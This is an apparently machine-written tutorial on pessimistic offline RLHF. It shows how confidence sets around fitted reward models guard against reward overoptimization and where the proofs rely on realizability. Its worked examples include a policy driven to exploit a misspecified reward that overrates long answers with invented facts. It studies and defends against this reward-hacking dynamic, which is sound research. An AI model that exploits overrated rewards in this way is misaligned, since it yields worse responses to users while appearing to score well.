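# Pessimistic confidence sets for reward models when no reward in the class is correct

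## Learning from logged preferences, and why pessimism helps

Offline preference learning means choosing how a system should respond to requests using only a fixed record of human choices between pairs of responses. It is one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. Learners usually fit a reward function, which gives responses numerical scores that agree with the recorded choices, and then look for a way of responding that scores well. Because the scores are only estimates, a hard enough search for high scores tends to find bad responses that the reward function overrates.

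A pessimistic learner keeps every candidate reward function that fits the logged preferences well enough, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those functions. This remedy has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that one of the candidate functions is the true one. That is hard to believe for a model of human judgement, so it matters where the proof uses this assumption.

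### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A prompt $x$ is a request, and a response $a$ is the whole text the system returns. A policy $\pi$ assigns each prompt a probability for every possible response, so a language model is a policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the prompt as the state of a decision problem and the response as the action. The problem has a single step because a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The log holds $n$ entries, each with a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which one a human annotator preferred. Learning is offline, meaning that the learner cannot ask for more labels.

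The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the labels to rewards. Write $r^*(x,a)$ for the true reward of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $a^1$ to $a^2$ is then

$$P(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a^1) - r^*(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward is preferred about 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95 percent. The model rules out cycles, so if annotators usually prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, they must usually prefer $a$ to $c$.

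Only the difference between two rewards appears in the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change any comparison probability, so even unlimited data cannot determine the absolute level. This does not affect the choice among policies, since the shift changes every policy's value by the same amount, but it does matter for measuring uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues give the example of one prompt with two responses, with feature vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparisons between them give information about the second coordinate but none about the first, so the uncertainty about either response's own reward is unbounded, while the uncertainty about the difference can be small. The solution is to subtract a common reference vector from all features and consider only differences. When each response has its own free reward, a difference is identifiable only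 if a chain of comparisons links the two responses.

A learner also has to decide which reward functions to consider. The reward class is the set of functions that it can represent and choose from. Zhu and colleagues use a linear class, $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top \phi(x,a)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features (typically a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed) and $\theta$ is a vector of weights of limited size. Maximum likelihood fitting selects the member of the class under which the observed labels are most probable. If $a_i^+$ is the preferred response in entry $i$ and $a_i^-$ the other one, the fitted reward $\hat r$ maximizes

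$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i^+) - r(x_i,a_i^-)\big).$$

Realizability is the assumption that the true reward belongs to the reward class. In the linear case, this means that some $\theta^*$ satisfies $r^*(x,a) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,a)$ for every prompt and response, including those not in the log. Zhu and colleagues assume it throughout their main analysis.

The learner then searches for a policy that scores well under $\hat r$. In language-model training, the search starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, the model before preference training, which usually also produced the logged responses. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, study the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus $\eta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from $\pi_0$. The divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities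 have moved, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The policy that maximizes this objective is proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,a)/\eta)$. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler alternative that draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest fitted reward.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further gains on the learned reward lower the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising.

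This effect is easy to confuse with a milder one. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the two terms are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise, so only half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward, but the true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that the decline they observed must have another cause. One candidate is error that grows in the regions where optimization takes the policy.

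This error has two possible sources. The log may hold too few comparisons, or the wrong ones, to determine the reward of the responses that the new policy favours, which more and better-placed data would fix. Or the reward class may contain no function that matches the truth, in which case some error remains however large the log grows. Zhu and colleagues study the first source alone. In a problem with four actions and a realizable linear reward, they show that the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one. Experiments with language models tend to mix the two sources. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators and trained models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. Both more parameters and more comparisons improved the true reward after optimization. But parameter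 count is a rough measure of what a class can express, because the larger models also learned faster from additional data.

Even without misspecification (the failure of realizability), data buy improvement slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse an idealized problem in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $s$. A learner sees $M$ comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$ from a reference policy that has no information about rewards. Its expected gain is at most

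$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Take $p=1$ and a generous $K$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million then raises the ceiling by only about 38 percent. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference policy adds risk without adding any gain that the comparisons could support. The independence assumption is severe, since real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, but the bound holds for every method of fitting.

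### Data coverage

Data coverage is how well the logged comparisons represent the responses that a policy would give. In the simplest setting, where the log records rewards directly, Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, measure it by dividing how often a prompt occurs in use by how often the log contains that prompt together with the policy's response. The largest such ratio over all prompts is the policy's concentrability coefficient. If prompts are equally frequent in the log and in use, and the policy's response makes up one percent of the logged responses to each prompt, the coefficient is 100. For comparisons and a linear class, coverage depends on whether the logged pairs differ along the feature directions in which the policy differs from the reference policy.

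Logged data can't cover every policy well for a language model, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Yet a greedy learner, which picks the policy with the highest estimated value, needs nearly that much coverage. Suppose that response A has a true reward of 1 and 10,000 noisy scores in the log, while a hundred other responses have a true reward of 0 and a single score each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of those hundred scores averages about 2.5, so the greedy learner picks a lucky response over A. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the errors and the choice, which favors the responses with the largest overestimates. Comparisons can be worse than scores. If a response's reward is fitted separately from the others and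 it won its only comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as that reward grows, and only the class's limit on reward size keeps the estimate finite.

Suppose the learner subtracts from each average an allowance for uncertainty, say $4/\sqrt{N}$ for a response with $N$ scores. Response A's average drops from 1 to 0.96, and the highest average among the others drops from 2.5 to about $-1.5$, so the learner picks A. An estimate minus such an allowance is a lower confidence bound (LCB).

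In online learning, where the learner can try things out, theorists recommend optimism instead. If the learner overrates an option, trying it produces the data that correct the estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an offline learner can't correct its estimates this way, and that optimism leads it to choose, with confidence, actions that have little support in its data.

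### Choosing the best guaranteed value

Write $V(\pi)$ for the true value of a policy, its expected true reward over prompts and responses. Pessimism takes a lower bound $\hat V(\pi)$ for each policy and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed value:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \hat V(\pi).$$

A confidence set contains the rewards in the class that the data do not rule out. Each policy's lowest value over this set can serve as the lower bound.

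The guarantee concerns regret, the amount by which $\hat\pi$ falls short of a comparator policy $\pi$. The comparator can be the best policy or any other that the learner could have chosen. Adding and subtracting the two lower bounds splits the regret into three parts:

$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimization error}} + \underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{spurious correlation}}.$$

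Jin and colleagues supplied the names, for problems with many steps; Li and colleagues give this single-step form. The identity is pure algebra and holds for any $\hat V$ at all. The optimization error is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound of all policies. The spurious correlation is the hard part for a greedy learner, as Xiong and colleagues point out, since the policy and the estimation error both depend on the same log. But if $\hat V(\pi') \le V(\pi')$ for every policy $\pi'$, it too is at most zero, whichever policy the learner ends up choosing. What remains is

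$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi).$$

The right-hand side involves only the comparator. Suppose that $\hat V$ is an estimate minus an allowance $\Gamma(\pi)$, and that the estimate is never off by more than the allowance. The regret against a comparator $\pi$ is then at most $2\Gamma(\pi)$, so it is small whenever the log covers the comparator well, even if the log has no data about other policies. A badly covered policy has a large allowance and therefore a low guaranteed value. If the learner picks it anyway, because its guaranteed value is the highest, its true value is at least that high. The learner does not need to know in advance which policies the log covers. In the four-action problem on which the greedy policy fails at every sample size, Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

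A pessimistic learner with a valid lower bound does at least as well as the reference policy $\pi_0$. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so it is natural to measure each policy's value as its gain over $\pi_0$. The gain of $\pi_0$ over itself is zero under every reward function, so its lower bound is exact, and taking $\pi_0$ as the comparator gives $V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi_0)$. Xiong and colleagues obtain this guarantee for one version of their algorithm, regardless of the log's coverage.

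Pessimism has drawbacks, and it is not the only way to get a guarantee. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares greedy and pessimistic learning in a common setting. The greedy bound depends on the worst coverage among all policies the class could favour, while the pessimistic bound depends only on the coverage of the best policy. However, the learner must know the size of the estimation error and the coverage coefficient of every policy to run the paper's pessimistic rule. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for a greedy policy in offline preference learning and describes the reduced computation as an important advantage.

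A KL penalty helps explain why optimizing the estimated reward greedily, without pessimism, can be tolerable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward makes no response more than $e^{1/\eta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so a log drawn from the reference policy gives some coverage of every policy that this optimization can produce. For $\eta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, so the coverage guarantee is weak.

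### The condition on the lower bound

The argument above requires the lower bound to hold for all policies simultaneously. It is not enough for each policy's bound to hold separately with 95 percent probability. Among many policies some bounds would fail, and maximizing the lower bound would favor policies whose bounds are too high.

Li and colleagues satisfy the condition by assuming that the true reward is linear in the features. Their confidence set then contains the true parameter with high probability, and when it does, the worst value over the set cannot exceed the true value. Zhu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues also assume a linear true reward. The lower bound can also hold when the set does not contain the true reward, because the worst of a set of wrong rewards may happen to lie below the true one.

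Without realizability, the lower bound may exceed a policy's true value. If it does so by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, the same algebra bounds the regret against $\pi$ by $V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi) + \varepsilon$. More data may not reduce the overshoot when the class causes it. Suppose the true reward rises with response length up to 200 words and then falls, all logged responses are shorter than 200 words, and the class contains only rewards proportional to length. With enough comparisons, every reward left in the confidence set increases with length. Each gives its highest score to the longest response available, so the pessimistic learner chooses it. Logging more such responses would narrow the set, but the remaining rewards would still increase with length.

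## How the two standard confidence sets are built

A confidence set contains the rewards that the logged data don't rule out. Zhu and colleagues work with linear rewards and include every weight vector close enough to the fitted one. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any reward class and include every reward under which the observed labels are nearly as probable as under the best-fitting reward.

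### An ellipsoid around the fitted weights

With a linear reward, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers $a_i^1$ to $a_i^2$ is $\sigma(\theta^\top u_i)$, where $u_i = \phi(x_i,a_i^1)-\phi(x_i,a_i^2)$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Entry $i$ of the log therefore carries information about the weights only along the direction $u_i$. Zhu and colleagues collect these differences in a data covariance matrix,

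$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i u_i^\top.$$

For two weight vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the quantity $(\theta-\theta')^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta')$ is the mean squared gap between the reward differences they predict on the logged pairs. It works as a squared distance between rewards, and it is zero for two rewards that agree on every logged pair, however much they disagree elsewhere. Adding a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix $I$ makes it positive in every direction. Writing $\|v\|_A$ for $\sqrt{v^\top A v}$, the confidence set is

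$$\Theta = \left\{\theta : \|\theta\|\le B,\ \ \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f\right\}.$$

This is an ellipsoid centred on the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, cut off where the weights exceed the class's size limit $B$. It is narrow in directions that many comparisons probe and wide in the others. The number $f$ is its radius:

$$f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

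Here $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the failure probability the learner accepts, and $C$ is a constant the proof leaves unspecified. The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the curve $\sigma$ over the reward differences the class allows. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, those differences reach at most $2LB$, and $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. The radius depends on $\gamma$ because lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of the difference. Annotators choose the better response almost every time whether it is ahead by 5 or by 6. If differences can be as large as 6, $1/\gamma$ is about 405, compared with 4 if all rewards were nearly equal, so the radius is about a hundred times larger.

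The worst case over an ellipsoid has a formula. Let $u_\pi$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, minus the average for the reference policy $\pi_0$. Under weights $\theta$, the gain of $\pi$ over $\pi_0$ is $\theta^\top u_\pi$, and its lowest value over the ellipsoid is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top u_\pi - f\,\|u_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits how far $\theta^\top u_\pi$ can move when $\theta$ moves a distance $f$ from $\hat\theta$. The size limit $B$ may exclude the worst point, in which case the formula lies slightly below the true minimum and is still a valid lower bound.

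Suppose there are two features, and 90 percent of the logged pairs differ by one unit of the first only and the rest by one unit of the second only. The allowance is then about $1.05f$ for a policy that adds one unit of the first feature and about $3.2f$ for a policy that adds one unit of the second. For a feature that never differs within a logged pair, the allowance is $f/\sqrt\lambda$. With the $\lambda$ that Zhu and colleagues recommend, this equals $\sqrt2\,CB$ at every sample size, because more comparisons of the same kind give no information about that feature.

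They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret against any comparator $\pi$ is at most $2f\|u_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. For a well-covered comparator, this bound falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. They also prove that no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The proof has to show that the ellipsoid contains the true weights $\theta^*$. Let $\mathcal L(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the labels, which $\hat\theta$ minimizes over the class. Then $\mathcal L(\hat\theta)\le\mathcal L(\theta^*)$, and this is the line that first uses realizability, because $\hat\theta$ has to beat only members of the class. The loss curves upward by at least $\gamma$ in the distance that $\Sigma$ defines, so $\hat\theta$ can be far from $\theta^*$ only if the loss slopes steeply at $\theta^*$. That slope is

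$$\nabla\mathcal L(\theta^*) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\sigma(\theta^{*\top}u_i)\big)u_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $a_i^1$ and 0 otherwise. Each bracket is a label minus its own probability, so it has mean zero and the sum is pure noise, with a size of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Dividing by $\gamma$ gives the radius. The claim of mean zero is the second use of realizability, since it requires $\sigma(\theta^{*\top}u_i)$ to be the actual probability of the label. The third use comes when the learner optimizes: because $\theta^*$ is in the set, the worst value over the set cannot exceed the true value.

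Without the assumption, some other member $\theta'$ of the class has to take the place of $\theta^*$. The fitted weights still have a loss no higher than that of $\theta'$, but each bracket now has a mean equal to the error of $\theta'$ in predicting that label, and averaging over more comparisons does not generally remove these errors. They do cancel if $\theta'$ is the likelihood projection, the member of the class that best fits unlimited preference data, and lies inside the size limit. Its errors then average to zero when weighted by the feature differences, because otherwise a small change of weights would improve the fit. With a suitably adjusted radius, the ellipsoid therefore still contains its target with the stated probability, but that target is now the likelihood projection instead of the true reward.

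The last step then gives a weaker guarantee. If $\theta'$ is in the set, the guaranteed value of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is at most its value under $\theta'$, which can exceed the true value by the error of $\theta'$ on the responses $\hat\pi$ gives. The likelihood measures errors only on logged pairs, and $\hat\pi$ may give quite different responses.

### Four responses and one unlucky label

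Zhu and colleagues give a four-action problem on which the greedy policy keeps failing as the log grows. It has a single prompt and true weights $(-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(1,1,0)$ | $-0.9$ | $n-1$, all against $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $-1$ | $n-1$ against $a_1$, one against $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | $(0,0,0)$ | $0$ | one, against $a_2$ |
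| $a_4$ | $(0,1,0)$ | $0.1$ | none |

Only the single comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$ gives information about the first weight. The worse response, $a_2$, wins it with probability 0.27. When that happens in a large log, maximum likelihood raises the first weight from its true value of $-1$ to about 1.4, the highest the size limit allows. The greedy policy then picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1. Enlarging the log doesn't help, because it adds only comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$. The proof by Zhu and colleagues covers only $n$ above 500, where this outcome and an unremarkable estimate of the second weight occur together often enough to give an expected loss of 0.13.

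We use $a_3$, whose features are all zero, as the reference. The gains of $a_1$ and $a_2$ over $a_3$ depend on the first weight, so their allowance is about $f\sqrt n$, which does not shrink. The gain of $a_4$ depends only on the second weight, and its allowance is close to $f$. Given enough data, the pessimistic learner therefore picks $a_4$, the best response, even though the annotator never saw it.

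The learner can need a lot of data, however. Setting the unspecified constant $C$ to 1, $\delta$ to 0.05 and $\lambda$ close to zero gives $f\approx 705/\sqrt n$ in this problem. The lower bound for $a_4$ then exceeds zero, the value of $a_3$, only after about 50 million comparisons. Until then, the learner chooses $a_3$ and loses 0.1.

The choice of $a_4$ also depends entirely on the reward class. Adding the second feature to $a_2$ gives $a_1$, and adding it to $a_3$ gives $a_4$, so a linear reward must change by the same amount in both cases. Suppose that $a_4$ has a reward of $-3$ and the other three rewards are unchanged. The log has the same distribution as before, and so does the ellipsoid. With enough data, the pessimistic learner still picks $a_4$ because its guaranteed gain over $a_3$ is positive, although the true gain is $-3$.

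### Keeping every reward that fits almost as well

Both the shape and the validity of the ellipsoid depend on the reward being linear in its parameters. When Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, the bound gains a term that measures the nonlinearity and does not vanish as $n$ grows. They leave open how to remove this term.

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, avoids distances between parameters altogether. Write $P_r(y_i)$ for the probability that reward $r$ gives to the $i$-th label, and $\ell(r)=\sum_i\log P_r(y_i)$ for the log-likelihood. The learner finds the best-fitting reward $\hat r$ in the class $\mathcal R$ and then forms a version space, which is a confidence set defined by a limit on how much worse than the best fit a reward may fit the data:

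$$\mathcal R_\zeta = \left\{r\in\mathcal R : \ell(r)\ge\ell(\hat r)-\zeta\right\}.$$

The limit $\zeta$ is the slack. Writing $V_r(\pi)$ for the value of $\pi$ under reward $r$, the learner then solves

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R_\zeta}\ \big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_0)\big].$$

Without the subtraction, shifting every reward down by the same amount would lower the minimum, even though the data don't determine the rewards' absolute level. Zhan and colleagues study problems with many steps, in which annotators compare whole trajectories. A single prompt and response is the one-step case.

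For a finite class of $N$ rewards, a slack of $\log(N/\delta)$ is enough to keep the true reward in the confidence set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Zhan and colleagues prove a more general version, but the finite case can be proved in four steps.

Fix a reward $r$ in the class and consider the likelihood ratio $P_r(y_i)/P_{r^*}(y_i)$ for one comparison. If the true probability of a label is 0.7 and $r$ puts it at 0.9, the ratio is $0.9/0.7$ with probability 0.7 and $0.1/0.3$ with probability 0.3, so its mean is $0.9+0.1=1$. The true probabilities always cancel in this way, which leaves the sum of the probabilities under $r$:

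$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{P_r(y_i)}{P_{r^*}(y_i)}\right]=\sum_{y}P_{r^*}(y)\,\frac{P_r(y)}{P_{r^*}(y)}=\sum_y P_r(y)=1.$$

The comparisons are independent, so the product of the $n$ ratios, $e^{\ell(r)-\ell(r^*)}$, also has mean one. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its mean, and here it gives

$$\Pr\left[e^{\ell(r)-\ell(r^*)}\ge \frac N\delta\right]\le\frac\delta N.$$

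Adding up these probabilities over the $N$ rewards (a union bound) shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward in the class satisfies

$$\ell(r) < \ell(r^*)+\log\frac N\delta.$$

This holds for the best fit $\hat r$ in particular, so $\ell(r^*)>\ell(\hat r)-\log(N/\delta)$ and the true reward passes the test.

With $\delta=0.05$, the slack $\log(N/\delta)$ is 9.9 for a thousand rewards and 16.8 for a million. It does not depend on $n$, so the tolerance per comparison is $\log(N/\delta)/n$ and the set tightens with more comparisons. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues cover the class with a finite number of envelopes, functions that lie just above the label probabilities of all the rewards they represent. The mean of the product is then at most $(1+1/n)^n\le e$ instead of one, and the number of envelopes replaces $N$. For a linear class, the logarithm of that number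 grows roughly as $d\log n$.

None of the four steps uses realizability. They require only that the denominator be the actual probability of the labels, whether or not any reward in the class produces it. Zhan and colleagues use realizability in the next line, where they conclude that $r^*$ lies in the version space because it satisfies the inequality and belongs to the class. Without that line, we know only that no member of the class has a log-likelihood more than $\log(N/\delta)$ above the truth's, which limits overfitting. The only reward certain to be in the set is then $\hat r$. Putting another member of the class in the denominator does not repair the argument, since the mean of the ratio can then exceed one and the mean of the product can grow exponentially with $n$.

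Zhan and colleagues use the assumption that the class contains $r^*$ a second time when they show that the version space is small. They bound the mean squared error of the preference probabilities that any reward $r$ in the set predicts, using the gap $\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)$. The definition of the set limits only $\ell(\hat r)-\ell(r)$. Bounding the first gap by the second requires $\ell(\hat r)\ge\ell(r^*)$, which is certain only if the class contains $r^*$. Otherwise the bound gains an extra term, the amount per comparison by which the best member of the class fits worse than $r^*$. If the misspecification shows up on the logged pairs, this term approaches a positive constant as the log grows, and the rewards in the set may remain wrong by a corresponding amount.

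Under realizability the remaining steps give a regret of at most

$$C_\pi\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of $\sigma$, like $1/\gamma$ before. The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ compares a reward's error on the gain of $\pi$ over $\pi_0$ with its root-mean-square error on the logged pairs, and takes the largest such ratio over the class. It is zero if $\pi$ is the reference policy, which yields the guarantee of doing no worse than $\pi_0$. For a linear class, Zhan and colleagues recover the bound for the ellipsoid up to logarithmic factors.

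The likelihood-based set can be much smaller than this comparison of bounds suggests. In the example with four responses, a class of 1,000 weight vectors that includes the true one gives a slack of 9.9. The single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ can change the log-likelihood by only about 1.4, so the set still contains weights under which $a_1$ and $a_2$ are bad, and the learner avoids both. The comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ determine the second weight to within about $\sqrt{80/n}$, and the learner moves to $a_4$ at around 8,000 comparisons instead of 50 million. Much of the gap comes from $\gamma$. The ellipsoid treats every comparison as if it had the smallest slope the class allows, whereas the likelihood depends on the actual slope, which is close to its maximum of $1/4$ for two responses as similar as $a_1$ and $a_2$.

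### Replacing the set with a penalty

Solving the max-min problem exactly means searching all the nearly best-fitting rewards for the worst one, for every policy under consideration. Zhan and colleagues call this computationally hard in general. They suggest dropping the constraint and charging each reward for its poor fit instead, but they do not analyse how well the resulting policy performs. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a guarantee for a method of this kind. Their policy is

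$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{w\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_b)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal L(r)=-\ell(r)/n$ is the average loss, $\pi_b$ is a baseline policy that the log covers, and $w$ is a positive weight. The minimum now runs over the whole class. A reward that makes $\pi$ look worse lowers the first term but raises the second if it fits the labels badly.

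The weight $w$ plays the part of the radius. Dividing the expression by $w$ shows that each unit of extra loss costs $1/w$ units of value. As $w$ approaches zero, only the best-fitting rewards matter and the method becomes greedy (apart from the KL penalty). As $w$ grows, rewards that fit poorly can set the worst case. For a linear class the correspondence can be worked out, because the loss near its minimum is approximately $\mathcal L(\hat\theta)+\tfrac12\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_H^2$, where $H$ is the covariance matrix with each pair weighted by the slope of $\sigma$ at that pair. Taking $\pi_b=\pi_0$ and leaving the KL term aside, the two lower bounds on a policy's gain are

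$$\underbrace{\hat\theta^\top u_\pi-\sqrt{2\zeta/n}\;\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}}_{\text{version space}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\hat\theta^\top u_\pi-\tfrac w2\,\|u_\pi\|^2_{H^{-1}}}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

With $w=\sqrt{2\zeta/n}$, the two agree for a policy whose width $\|u_\pi\|_{H^{-1}}$ is 2. The penalty is less pessimistic than the other construction for policies that the log covers better than this one, and more pessimistic for those it covers worse.

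The penalized value can exceed the true gain, so it is only an approximate lower bound. The minimum runs over all rewards in the class, so it is at most the expression at $r=r^*$. After the constant $\mathcal L(\hat r)$ is subtracted, this expression equals the true gain plus $(\mathcal L(r^*)-\mathcal L(\hat r))/w$, and the slack argument bounds the second term by $\log(N/\delta)/(nw)$. Increasing $w$ shrinks this bound but also lowers the guaranteed value of good comparators. The two effects balance when $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/n}$, the rate at which the radius of the version space shrinks.

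Liu and colleagues choose the weight this way, setting it to $\sqrt{24\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/n}\,/(1+e^R)^2$ for rewards between 0 and $R$, where $\mathcal N$ is a covering number that replaces $N$. With $R=1$, $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)=10$ and $n=10{,}000$ comparisons, the weight is about 0.011. The regret then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, with a factor that grows as the square of the coverage coefficient, plus a term for the KL divergence of the comparator from $\pi_0$. For a neural network the covering number is rarely known in a useful form, so a practitioner has to tune the weight.

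Liu and colleagues use realizability in this proof when they substitute $r^*$ into the minimum. If they substituted another member $r'$, the overshoot would have two parts: the error of $r'$ on the chosen policy's gain, and $(\mathcal L(r')-\mathcal L(\hat r))/w$. The prescribed weight $w$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the second part grows as $\sqrt n$ if $r'$ fits worse than the best member by a fixed amount per comparison. The bound is then useful only for members that fit almost as well as the likelihood projection, even if another member is more accurate on the responses that $\hat\pi$ gives.

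To train language models, Liu and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum. They prove that this is legitimate under a condition that convex classes such as the linear one satisfy, and that a class of neural networks may not. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/\eta}$, so each reward can be written in terms of its policy. The problem becomes a single loss for the policy network $\pi_\theta$:

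$$w\eta\;\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_b}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L\big(\eta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)\big).$$

The first term rewards imitation of the baseline, for which Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the log. The second is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They illustrate the effect of the imitation term with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a log with one comparison, in which the best response beat the middle one. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the middle response has probability zero, so it allows a policy that gives the worst response half the time. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to the best response.

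In this form, each reward equals $\eta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ up to a constant for each prompt, so the policies the network can express determine the reward class. Realizability then requires that some $\theta$ make $\pi_\theta$ exactly proportional to $\pi_0e^{r^*/\eta}$ for every prompt.

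## What it means for no reward in the class to be correct

Realizability is an exact condition, so its failure covers everything from a negligible error to a useless class. Because comparisons identify only differences in reward, two rewards count as equal if they give every response the same gain over the reference policy. Write

$$g_r(x,a)=r(x,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,a')\big]$$

for the gain of response $a$ under reward $r$. A class is misspecified if every reward $r$ in it has $g_r(x,a)\ne g_{r^*}(x,a)$ for at least one prompt and response. By this definition, a class whose best member is off by 0.001 on a single response is misspecified. What matters in practice is the size of the approximation error, and that depends on where one looks for it.

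### Three responses and three candidate rewards

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards 0, 1 and $-2$. Response $a$ might be a short correct answer, $b$ a fuller correct answer, and $c$ a very long answer with invented facts. Annotators compared only $a$ with $b$. The reference policy always gives $a$, so a response's gain is its reward minus that of $a$. The class contains three reward models.

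| Reward | Value of $(a,b,c)$ | Error on $b$ | Error on $c$ | Largest error | Squared error on the log | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | $(0,\ 1,\ 2)$ | $0$ | $+4$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $r_2$ | $(0,\ 0.8,\ -2)$ | $-0.2$ | $0$ | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| $r_3$ | $(0,\ -0.1,\ -2)$ | $-1.1$ | $0$ | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0 |

Reward $r_1$ grows with length. Because it predicts the choices between $a$ and $b$ perfectly, no test of fit on the log can detect that it overrates $c$ by 4. Reward $r_2$ is never wrong by more than 0.2. Reward $r_3$ is correct on $c$ but scores $b$ slightly below $a$.

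### Four measures of approximation error

The largest error over all prompts and responses is $\max_{x,a}|g_r(x,a)-g_{r^*}(x,a)|$. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses this error to state its assumption about how wrong the model can be, because a function whose largest error is small stays accurate under any new policy.

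The average squared error on logged data is the mean squared gap between $r$ and $r^*$ on that data. The ellipsoid uses the same kind of gap as its squared distance. This error does not include responses outside the log.

The error under a policy $\pi$ is the error in that policy's gain, $|\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi}[g_r(x,a)-g_{r^*}(x,a)]|$. In the example, this is the error on $b$ if the policy always answers $b$, and the error on $c$ if it always answers $c$.

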